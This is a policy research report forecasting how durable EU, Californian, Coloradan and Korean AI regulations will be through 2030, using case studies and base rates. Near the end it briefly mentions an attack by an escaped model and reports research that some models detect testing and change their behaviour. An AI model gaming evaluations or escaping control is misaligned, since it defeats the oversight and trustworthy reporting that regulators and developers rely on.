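Shifts in power therefore seem to explain when a rule comes under attack better than whether the attack succeeds. Success depends more on how many people must agree to the change, which helps explain why one director could halt the consumer bureau's work while bills to override state AI laws kept failing in Congress.

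### What research on dismantling adds

Political scientists call the cutting or removal of existing policies "policy dismantling". Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill distinguish four dismantling strategies by whether politicians actively decide to weaken a policy and whether they want people to notice (Gravey and Jordan, *Policy dismantling at EU level*).

Politicians who want credit for cutting a rule do it openly, as the EU did with the sustainability directives. Some announce cuts they never make. In 2001, the Commission set out to cut the number of existing EU policies by 25% within four years and missed the target. Politicians who want to avoid blame can move a policy to another body or level of government. They can also leave a rule unchanged as circumstances change. California would be doing this if it never revised SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, which the attack on Hugging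 Face did not meet.

Between 1992 and 2016, European governments repeatedly listed environmental laws they wanted to weaken, but very few of those laws became much weaker. Gravey and Jordan conclude that the early attempts were mostly symbolic and that later ones failed to win over enough governments. Public opposition also mattered in one case, when the Commission reviewed two directives on birds and habitats. More than 500,000 people sided with environmental groups in the consultation, and in December 2016 the Commission declared the directives fit for purpose.

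Gravey and Jordan also warned that the Commission had begun to favour cuts, which would leave only the greener governments and the Parliament to resist them. The omnibus bills have confirmed this warning. Tsakalogianni (2026), in *Omnibus Packages and the Erosion of the Foundations of EU Environmental Law*, argues that three of the bills, on chemicals, food safety and the environment, weaken protection in the name of simplification. The EU's procedure for changing laws protects existing laws much better when the Commission opposes the change. The Commission also held no public consultation on the sustainability cuts, so opponents had no chance to repeat the 2016 campaign.

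Much research on policy feedback concerns benefits such as pensions, which create their own supporters. Jordan and Matt (2014), in *Designing policies that intentionally stick*, point out that regulation often creates opponents instead, because it puts concentrated costs on the companies it targets. Its designers therefore have to plan for opposition. Jordan and Moore (2022), in *The durability–flexibility dialectic*, collect ways to do so, including independent oversight and rules that lead companies to make investments they cannot recover.

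Jordan and Moore also distinguish the survival of a policy's instruments and goals from that of its results. The GDPR has kept its text, but a company that pays only 0.5% of its fines has little reason to fear them. A rule that nobody can change may stop fitting the problem, so Jordan and Moore discuss clauses that require a review on a fixed date. But when a rule is under heavy lobbying, these clauses give opponents a scheduled chance to reopen it.

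### Agencies that outlast their work

An agency provides expert staff and a budget to enforce a law, but whoever controls the agency can leave both unused. Enforcement then depends largely on whether outsiders can force the agency to act. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts normally refuse to review an agency's decision not to bring a case. So although the consumer bureau's union could protect jobs, consumers had little hope of making the bureau revive the cases it dropped.

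Under the GDPR, people can take a data protection authority to court if it does not handle their complaint or tell them about its progress within three months. The campaign group noyb won such a case in Sweden in 2022 over a complaint about Spotify, and the Swedish authority fined the company the next year. This right has not made the Irish authority quick, but it makes it harder for a new commissioner to stop work on complaints.

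Illinois avoids the problem by letting individuals enforce the law. That works for fingerprints because an employee knows a machine has scanned her finger. It would work less well for a faulty implant or a dangerous AI model, because someone with technical knowledge has to look for the fault before anyone is hurt.

### Companies that have already paid to comply

The clearest evidence that companies will defend a rule they once fought comes from American power plants. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the mercury and other toxic pollutants that coal- and oil-fired plants may emit. The industry challenged the rule all the way to the Supreme Court, which found in 2015 that the agency had not properly considered the cost. But by April 2016, almost all the plants still running had installed any equipment they needed to comply.

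Two years later, the first Trump administration was reconsidering the rule. In a joint letter whose signatories included the Clean Energy Group (2018), the main associations of American power companies and two trade unions asked it to keep the rule. The industry had already spent more than $18 billion on complying, and many state regulators were still deciding whether companies could pass the cost on to customers. The law professor Richard Revesz said the companies probably wanted to be sure of recovering their money (Reilly, 2018, *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule*).

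The rule had also removed some of its opponents. According to the letter, companies had dismantled plants that closed partly because of the rule and could not bring them back. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network (2015) argues that the most durable reforms last because they change politics in this way, not because legislators have made them hard to alter.

In 2020 the EPA withdrew the legal finding behind the mercury rule but kept the limits. The letter may have helped, although repealing the limits would also have been hard to defend in court. The second Trump administration also kept the original limits, and in February 2026 it repealed only a stricter version that the Biden administration had adopted in 2024.

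That repeal suggests that companies defend a rule they already obey only if they would lose money without it, and even a company that complies fully may lose nothing. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) reports that critics cited the EPA's own finding that 93% of the industry already met the 2024 standard for particles. But most of those plants had met the standard before it existed, so they had spent little because of it and would lose little if it were repealed.

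Compliant companies that defend a rule can also lose. Resources for the Future's *Why Auto Companies Are Bucking Trump Administration* explains that carmakers asked the first Trump administration for stricter fuel standards than it wanted, partly because they had to meet other countries' standards anyway. The administration still loosened the standards in 2020. In January 2025, Nestlé, Unilever and others told the European Commission that companies had "already invested significant resources" in the EU's sustainability rules, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major businesses urge Commission to ensure 'Omnibus' approach will not allow renegotiation* (2025). Forty companies in the Netherlands made a similar appeal. The power companies had spoken through associations that covered nearly their whole industry, while in Brussels the main employers' federation was asking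 for cuts to the rules.

Companies that are still preparing to comply, by contrast, have an interest in delay. European banks, which use AI to decide who gets credit, welcomed the delay to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

Compliance staff may be weaker defenders of regulation than they seem. *In-House Regulators*, an essay in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that compliance departments will outlast the rules that led companies to create them. If so, some good practices will survive a repeal, but compliance staff will have less reason to oppose it. This would help explain why privacy officers did not rally against the Commission's changes to the GDPR.

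Company size matters as well. The economists Macedoni and Weinberger used machine learning to classify more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the company supported or opposed a regulation. Companies at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support strict rules than those at the 25th. They argue that a large company can easily afford a $500,000 legal team, while the same expense can ruin a small competitor and leave the large company with more customers. Among companies of similar size, those with more money tied up in equipment were more likely to oppose regulation. The example of the power companies suggests that once companies have adapted such equipment to comply with a rule, it can give them a reason to keep the rule.

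Legislators who exempt small companies from a rule may lose some support from large ones, because the rule no longer gives large companies an advantage over smaller rivals. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53, although the law's main duties don't apply to small developers. It may have done so because the law gave it an advantage over other large developers. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so it had less to change. *Enemy of My Enemy* models a similar situation in climate policy, in which two competing companies lobby over rules that one can adjust to more cheaply than the other.

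### Standards that arrive before the deadline

In July 2025 more than forty European companies asked for a pause in two parts of the AI Act, the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models. The duties for general-purpose models had a finished code of practice and began on time, while legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which had no finished standards.

The code helped the general-purpose duties survive because, once it was published, companies could no longer argue that nobody had told them what to do. But the duties also cover far fewer companies, and the Commission could defend them more easily once they had taken effect.

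The general standards for sustainability reporting were ready in time for the first companies to use them, but their length became an argument for cutting back the law. A standard probably protects a rule best if it is ready early and short enough for an ordinary company to follow.

### Two pairs of similar laws

The GDPR and the AI Act's high-risk duties came from the same institutions, and the Commission proposed changes to both on the same day in November 2025. Eight months later, the high-risk duties had a new start date, while the changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation. The GDPR had legal support from the Charter and established authorities to defend it. Delay also favored the GDPR because its existing rules stayed in force while legislators disagreed, whereas the approaching start date for the high-risk duties put pressure on everyone to accept a deal.

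The GDPR faced a similar deadline in 2018. Legislators did not postpone the law, even though many national authorities lacked the money or legal powers they needed when it began to apply. Companies could at least start complying without technical standards. The public was also paying attention, because two months earlier newspapers had revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used data from millions of Facebook users for political campaigns.

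Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 are a closer match in several respects. Democrats controlled both states, both laws left enforcement to the attorney general, and neither let individuals sue over most violations. But Colorado's act covered far more companies, and Colorado's governor wanted it changed.

The time between a law's signing and its effective date may have mattered as much. Colorado's act was due to take effect more than twenty months after Polis signed it, which gave legislators time to postpone it in August 2025. The postponement gave them the 2026 regular session to replace it. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, while California's legislature was in recess, so opponents had no session in which to seek a delay.

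A short gap before a law takes effect is hard to copy, though. SB 53 required little preparation, whereas a landlord in Colorado would have needed time to set up a risk programme. The more a law demands, the longer companies need to prepare, which gives opponents more time to change it. Legislators can reduce this risk by starting the easiest duties early, so that at least part of the law is in force when lobbying over the rest begins.

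### How far nine cases can go

Nine cases are too few to separate eight possible causes, since even simple yes-or-no features would allow 256 combinations. The features in the table also tend to occur together. Missing standards, for example, delay a law, and the delay gives time for power to shift. Several entries, such as whether an industry is divided, are matters of judgement. Above all, these are well-known cases, and a law usually becomes well known because people fight over it.

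This selection probably explains why the laws in the table changed so quickly. Legislators weakened or delayed at least five of the nine within eight years of passing them. At the rate Berry, Burden and Howell found for young federal programmes, about 31%, or roughly three of the nine, would have changed in that time.

Some of the patterns agree with larger studies. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side defending existing policy has a large advantage, which fits the failed bills in Illinois and Congress. The repeated changes to dates and size thresholds fit Freitas-Groff's finding that policies are less likely to last when people can bargain over how far they go.

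The cases fit less well with research on the age of laws. Ragusa and Birkhead studied 111 notable American repeals and found that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then drops sharply, according to Patashnik's review of their book in Washington Monthly. But Colorado replaced its act after two years, and the EU cut its reporting directive less than four years after adopting it. The long wait before these laws applied may have made them vulnerable unusually early. The study also counts repeals, while most of the changes in the table were delays or amendments, which need not follow the same pattern.

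The evidence conflicts most sharply on policy feedback, the idea that policies build their own support. Freitas-Groff found no sign of it, but trial lawyers in Illinois and power companies across the United States clearly came to defend rules that affected their income. Both findings can be right if such defenders are rare and matter mainly for rules under constant attack. Nine cases are too few to show how often a rule gains them.

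## How durable AI rules are likely to be through 2030

Past cases give a starting point for forecasts about AI rules. The table lists probabilities for events that will clearly have happened or not by a certain date, because "durable" is too vague to forecast. The probabilities are this report's own estimates as of December 2026.

| Event | Estimate | What would change it most |
|---|---|---|
| The EU repeals the AI Act by the end of 2030 without moving its main duties to another law | 2% | A Commission proposal to repeal it |
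| Legislators postpone the high-risk duties for listed areas again before 2 December 2027 | 35% | Whether most of the missing standards appear by summer 2027 |
| A new EU law frees more AI systems or companies from some of the act's duties by the end of 2030 | 75% | The final text of the medical device reform |
| The Commission fines a provider of a general-purpose model under the act by the end of 2028 | 45% | Whether it opens a formal case by spring 2027 |
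| Congress overrides SB 53's main duties, or California repeals them, by the end of 2028 | 20% | A Senate bill with an override and backing from both parties |
| Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 96% | A special session or a court order in December |
| Colorado can penalise violations committed on that day | 5% | A change to the federal court's order of April 2026 |

### What happened to other EU laws after a first delay

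The AI Act's high-risk duties now start in December 2027 for the areas the Act lists, after one postponement. Legislators had already postponed several other large EU laws, and some of those laws then began to apply on the new date.

| Law | First postponement | Moved again before the new date? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II, on insurers' capital | From November 2012 to January 2014 | Yes, to January 2016 | It applied in 2016 |
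| MiFID II, on trading in shares, bonds and other investments | From January 2017 to January 2018 | No | It applied, and legislators loosened some duties in 2021 |
| PRIIPs, on information sheets for small investors | From December 2016 to January 2018 | No | It applied, but many investment funds stayed exempt until the end of 2022 |
| Medical devices | From May 2020 to May 2024 for some low-risk devices | Yes | The Commission proposed fewer checks |
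| Deforestation | From December 2024 to December 2025 | Yes, to December 2026 for larger companies | Legislators also reduced the paperwork |
| Sustainability reporting | By two years for companies that had not started | No | Legislators exempted nearly 90% of the companies |
| Due diligence on suppliers | From July 2027 to July 2028 | Yes, to July 2029 | Legislators exempted most of the companies |

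The deforestation law bars products such as coffee, cocoa and beef from the EU market if they come from recently cleared land. In 2025 the Commission asked for more time because it feared its computer system could not handle all the declarations companies would have to file.

Four of the seven laws had a date moved a second time. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a count into a forecast. If something happened *k* times in *n* cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary case in which it happened and one in which it did not, which stops a handful of cases from producing a forecast of 0% or 100%. Here that gives (4 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 56%.

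Sustainability reporting also counts if we include cases where legislators either moved the date again or cut the duties before those duties began to apply. That makes five of seven cases, and the rule gives 67%.

The 56% figure is rough. The list is an incomplete set of well-known cases, and the two sustainability laws went through the same omnibus, so they are hardly separate evidence. Leaving out the due diligence directive lowers the figure to 50%, while counting the two laws as one case that moved again raises it to 63%.

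### Will the high-risk dates move again?

The seven laws differ in whether what was missing at the first start date was ready by the second. MiFID II was first delayed because its data systems were not ready, and PRIIPs because the Parliament had rejected the first version of its detailed rules in September 2016. The detailed rules for both laws were largely complete by spring 2017, eight or nine months before the new start date, and neither law was delayed again. As their new dates approached, insurers were still waiting for rules, device makers for notified bodies, and coffee importers for a working computer system, and legislators postponed all three dates again.

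The AI Act still lacks most of its harmonised standards. The European Parliament's research service reported in October 2026 that the standards organisations had missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request and 14 months before the high-risk duties start. The others were still in development.

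The other standards should not take another 41 months each, because the committee is working on them at the same time. But it has already missed two deadlines. A 60% chance that most of them will be published by summer 2027 seems reasonable.

Laplace's rule can then be applied separately to the two kinds of case. Where the missing piece arrived, legislators moved the date in none of two cases, which gives 1/4, or 25%. Where it did not, they moved it in three of three, which gives 4/5, or 80%. (The sustainability laws drop out, because nothing comparable was missing.)

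Both figures are probably too high for the AI Act. Legislators have just chosen fixed dates over flexible ones, and the Commission can write technical specifications itself if the standards aren't ready. Lowering the figures to 20% and 60% is a judgement, and someone who thinks the EU will always postpone its deadlines again could reasonably leave them unchanged.

| | Chance | Chance of another delay in that case | Contribution |
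|---|---|---|---|
| Most standards appear by summer 2027 | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| They do not | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Total | | | 36% |

That rounds to the 35% in the first table. The total would rise to 44% if the chance of timely standards were 40%, and fall to 28% if it were 80%. News about the standards should therefore change the forecast more than statements by ministers or trade associations.

If the Commission has not proposed another delay to the AI Act by early 2027, that would be only weak evidence that it won't. The AI omnibus took eight months to become law, but the delay to the sustainability rules took less than seven weeks, so a proposal made as late as September could still become law in time.

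### Repeal is unlikely, but smaller cuts are likely

Full repeal is the least likely event in the first table. Young American spending programmes ended at a rate of roughly 1% a year. At that rate, the AI Act would have a 4% chance of ending within four years. The EU's procedure justifies a lower figure, because only the Commission can propose a repeal, and it has so far preferred to amend the act. Repeal would also remove much of the work of the Commission's own AI Office.

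A further cut in scope is much more likely because there are many chances for one. The Commission's December 2025 bill would treat AI in medical devices much as the 2026 amendment treats AI in machinery. Makers of toys, lifts and radio equipment can now ask why they must follow two laws when makers of machinery follow one.

Many of these cuts would be small, and some would be sensible, because a second set of paperwork adds little for a scanner that already needs a notified body's approval. A cut as deep as the one to sustainability reporting is much less likely. There is perhaps a 15% chance that a law will exempt at least half of today's high-risk systems from the main duties by the end of 2030. Most systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit, are not covered by another product law to which legislators could move the duties.

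### How fast the Commission fines large companies

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself, so its record is a better guide than the Irish privacy authority's. It already enforces two other digital laws against the largest companies: the Digital Services Act (DSA) since 2023 and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) since 2024. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The DMA restricts how the most powerful platforms treat their competitors and business customers, with fines of up to 10%.

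| Company | Law | Fine | Case opened | Decision | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | DMA | €500 million | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 |
| Meta | DMA | €200 million | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 |
| X | DSA | €120 million | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 |
| AliExpress | DSA | €550 million | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 |
| Google | DMA | €890 million | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 |

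These five decisions took 21 months on average. According to Stanciuc's *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (2026), the fine was Google's first under the DMA, for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers in its Play Store. The South China Morning Post's *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury* (2026) reports that it was the largest total against any one company under that law. But Google's parent company took in about $400 billion in 2025, so the fine was roughly 0.25% of a year's revenue, one-fortieth of the maximum.

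The European Commission imposed its first fines under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) thirteen and a half months after the law's duties began, and its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) a little over 27 months after. It gained the power to fine AI model providers on 2 August 2026. At the DMA's pace, it would impose the first of those fines in September 2027, and at the DSA's pace, in mid-November 2028.

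That comparison is somewhat too favourable, because the Commission opened its first DMA cases within three weeks and its first DSA case within four months. By early December 2026 the AI Office had sent two rounds of questions about the summer's incidents but had not announced a formal case. If a case takes 21 months, the office must open one by the end of March 2027 to impose a fine by the end of 2028.

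The office also has to prove its case with a small staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The AliExpress decision shows how much testing a strong case can need. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission found that the shopping site was recommending illegal products to customers and that counterfeit clothes and unsafe toys had stayed on sale for weeks after someone had flagged them. Evidence about a model's training is harder to get than evidence from a shopping site anyone can browse, because only the developer can see how the model behaved during training.

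The AI Act also lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer, and it has sent such requests to more than thirty companies. A first fine would be easier to impose this way, because the Commission would only have to show that the company had failed to reply properly, not that its model was dangerous. This possibility keeps the estimate as high as 45%, although a company that is late with its documents may hand them over when the Commission threatens a fine.

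A fine would not settle whether the rules work. X offered changes after it was fined, and the Commission accepted them on 15 July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). X's owner is still trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

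### American trade pressure

The United States has used both tariffs and lawyers to fight these laws. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 21 July in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress wanted an investigation of both the DSA and the DMA under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president retaliate against foreign policies that unfairly burden American business. The Commission fined Google two days later.

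President Trump answered on 24 July that he would open such an investigation at once, and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the EU's fines on Google totalled more than 2% of the EU's budget, according to 冯's *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Yan Guangpu, an analyst quoted in the article, points out that the retaliation could hurt European exporters outside the technology sector.

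Retaliatory tariffs would change who lobbies against technology regulation. A Bordeaux winemaker with no opinion on how Google ranks hotels would object strongly to a 100% tariff and could take that objection to the French government. Earlier in 2026 Trump had threatened that tariff over taxes on digital services. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports a similar threat to every EU country planning such a tax. Olson's argument about concentrated costs would then apply to two groups opposing the regulation, technology companies and exporters, because both have more at stake than the average user.

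So far, the threats have not stopped enforcement. In July the Commission found that Instagram and Facebook broke the DSA with addictive features such as endless scrolling (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). In November it told TikTok to change its recommendations (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). These findings are preliminary, and the companies can still reply before the Commission decides on a fine.

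The US trade representative's office gave a different official reason for the tariffs it proposed in late November, citing excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies (USTR, 2026). The proposed rate for EU goods is 15%, and comments are due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). European governments may still hope to lower the rate by going easier on American technology companies.

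The pressure may have delayed or reduced fines, though this is hard for outsiders to observe. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner reportedly held up a competition fine on Google during tariff talks, but the Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. This is some evidence that trade officials can delay a decision more easily than they can cancel it.

Most of the leading AI providers are American, so almost any large fine would provoke the US government. A Chinese developer might be an easier first target. The largest DSA fine went to AliExpress, which belongs to China's Alibaba, but one case is weak evidence that regulators prefer Chinese targets. Without the trade dispute, the estimated chance of a first fine would be about 55% instead of 45%.

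### SB 53 and Colorado's new law

Overriding SB 53 would take a federal law, and every attempt to pass one since 2025 has failed. But the attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for a national law, and two more years of negotiation could produce a deal. Of the estimated 20% chance that SB 53 is overridden or repealed, 18 percentage points are therefore for an override by Congress and two are for a repeal in California.

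If the override came with a duty of care or a power to block models, the event would still count as a "yes" even though companies would face stricter rules than before. A court could also strike SB 53 down on free speech grounds, a separate event with perhaps a 5% chance by the end of 2028.

Colorado's legislators do not return until mid-January, so they could stop the new law from taking effect on 1 January only in a special session. It will therefore almost certainly start on time, whether or not the attorney general has finished the detailed rules. But because of the federal court's April 2026 order, it could go unenforced for months.

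### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after its publication, but the government promised not to fine companies for at least the first year so that they could learn what the rules meant. The act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, to manage the risks of the most powerful models, and to explain and supervise "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending.

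A grace period on fines leaves the duties in force, whereas stopping the clock postpones them. Cautious companies start to comply, and they may then object if competitors escape the same cost. Once the grace period ends, a ministry can start fining companies without another vote. But the ministry can also extend the grace period without a vote, while another EU delay would at least need a public decision by the Parliament and the Council.

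The maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), whereas a model provider in the EU risks at least €15 million. Korean companies therefore have less reason to lobby against the law, much as unpaid fines may have protected the text of the GDPR. South Korea has an estimated 15% chance of fining any company under the act by the end of 2027. If it does and the law survives unchanged, that would be good evidence for starting a law on time with a short grace period before penalties, as the EU could have done with its high-risk rules.

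### What experts expected

Few published forecasts put numbers on whether AI rules will last. Official timetables are forecasts of a kind, and the Parliament's research service writes that the AI Act should be fully effective on 2 August 2028. That date is closer to an intention than a settled deadline, because there is a 35% chance of another delay for the listed areas alone.

The most relevant expert survey is a Policy Delphi, which asks a panel for its opinions over several rounds to bring out disagreements. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024, just before the AI Act entered into force. Of these, 34% thought the act's risk-based approach was likely to prove future-proof, 24% thought it unlikely, and 43% were neutral. The panel also reached no strong consensus on whether the AI Office would become a powerful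 enforcer, which is consistent with an estimated 45% chance of a first fine.

The experts agreed most about resources. When asked what would keep the act up to date, 84% said it was important that the AI Office and national authorities have enough money and staff, and 67% said it was very important. Only 55% said the same of standardisation, which ranked fifth of six factors. Two years later, the main justification for the first delay was that the standards were late.

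The experts may still have been right. Ojanen and colleagues asked about keeping up with new technology, and a law can fail at that without anyone lobbying against it. The panel was small and unbalanced. The researchers invited 203 people but received only 22 responses in the first round, two of them from industry, and 19 in the second, one of them from industry. People from companies might have put more weight on standards, because they would have to use them. 80% of the panel opposed relying on industry to regulate itself, so it probably contained few people who would later ask for a delay.

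### What could overturn these estimates

A serious AI incident would change several of the estimates, but not all in the same direction. If a hiring program turned out to have rejected thousands of qualified people because of their age, another delay to the high-risk rules would be hard to defend, and its probability might fall from 35% to 15%. A second attack by an escaped model would put more pressure on the AI Office and could raise the chance of a fine to 60%. But public anger after an incident also makes new rules more likely, and the same attack might persuade Congress to pass a national law that overrides SB 53.

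The European elections of June 2029 come too late to affect the December 2027 date, but they could affect later cuts. After the 2024 elections, legislators needed ten months to delay the sustainability rules and twenty to cut them. At the same pace, they could pass a delay to parts of the AI Act by April 2030 but would not finish a large cut until February 2031. France's presidential election in April 2027 matters sooner, since a new French government could support or oppose another delay in the Council that summer.

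A US federal law could also affect the EU's AI Act. If Congress gave the federal government the power to block unsafe models, American companies would find it harder to argue that only Europe burdens them, which would make the Act safer from cuts. If Congress passed weak rules instead, the administration might press the EU to accept compliance with those rules as enough, which could add to the demands for cuts.

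The hardest risk to forecast is that the rules stay in force but no longer fit the technology. Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act depends largely on its intended purpose, which works for a program sold to rank job applicants but less well for a general assistant that a manager asks to read 300 applications and pick ten. The Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses without a full new law, and 78% of the Delphi panel thought such updates important, but a longer list does not help much if one product can do everything on it.

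Disclosure rules may also work less well for newer AI models than for simple programs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six AI governance arrangements, from those covering courts' sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of leading developers. A company can be made to reveal how a simple sentencing program works, and an outsider can then check it. But some recent models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so published test results may reveal little about what they do elsewhere. Rost rated all six cases alone and acknowledges that the weakest arrangements covered the most capable models, so the comparison can't separate the effects of weak governance from those of model capability.

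If Rost is right, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice could pass every test in the first table and still protect people less each year. A company would publish its framework, run its evaluations and report the results on time, but its model would behave differently after the evaluations ended.
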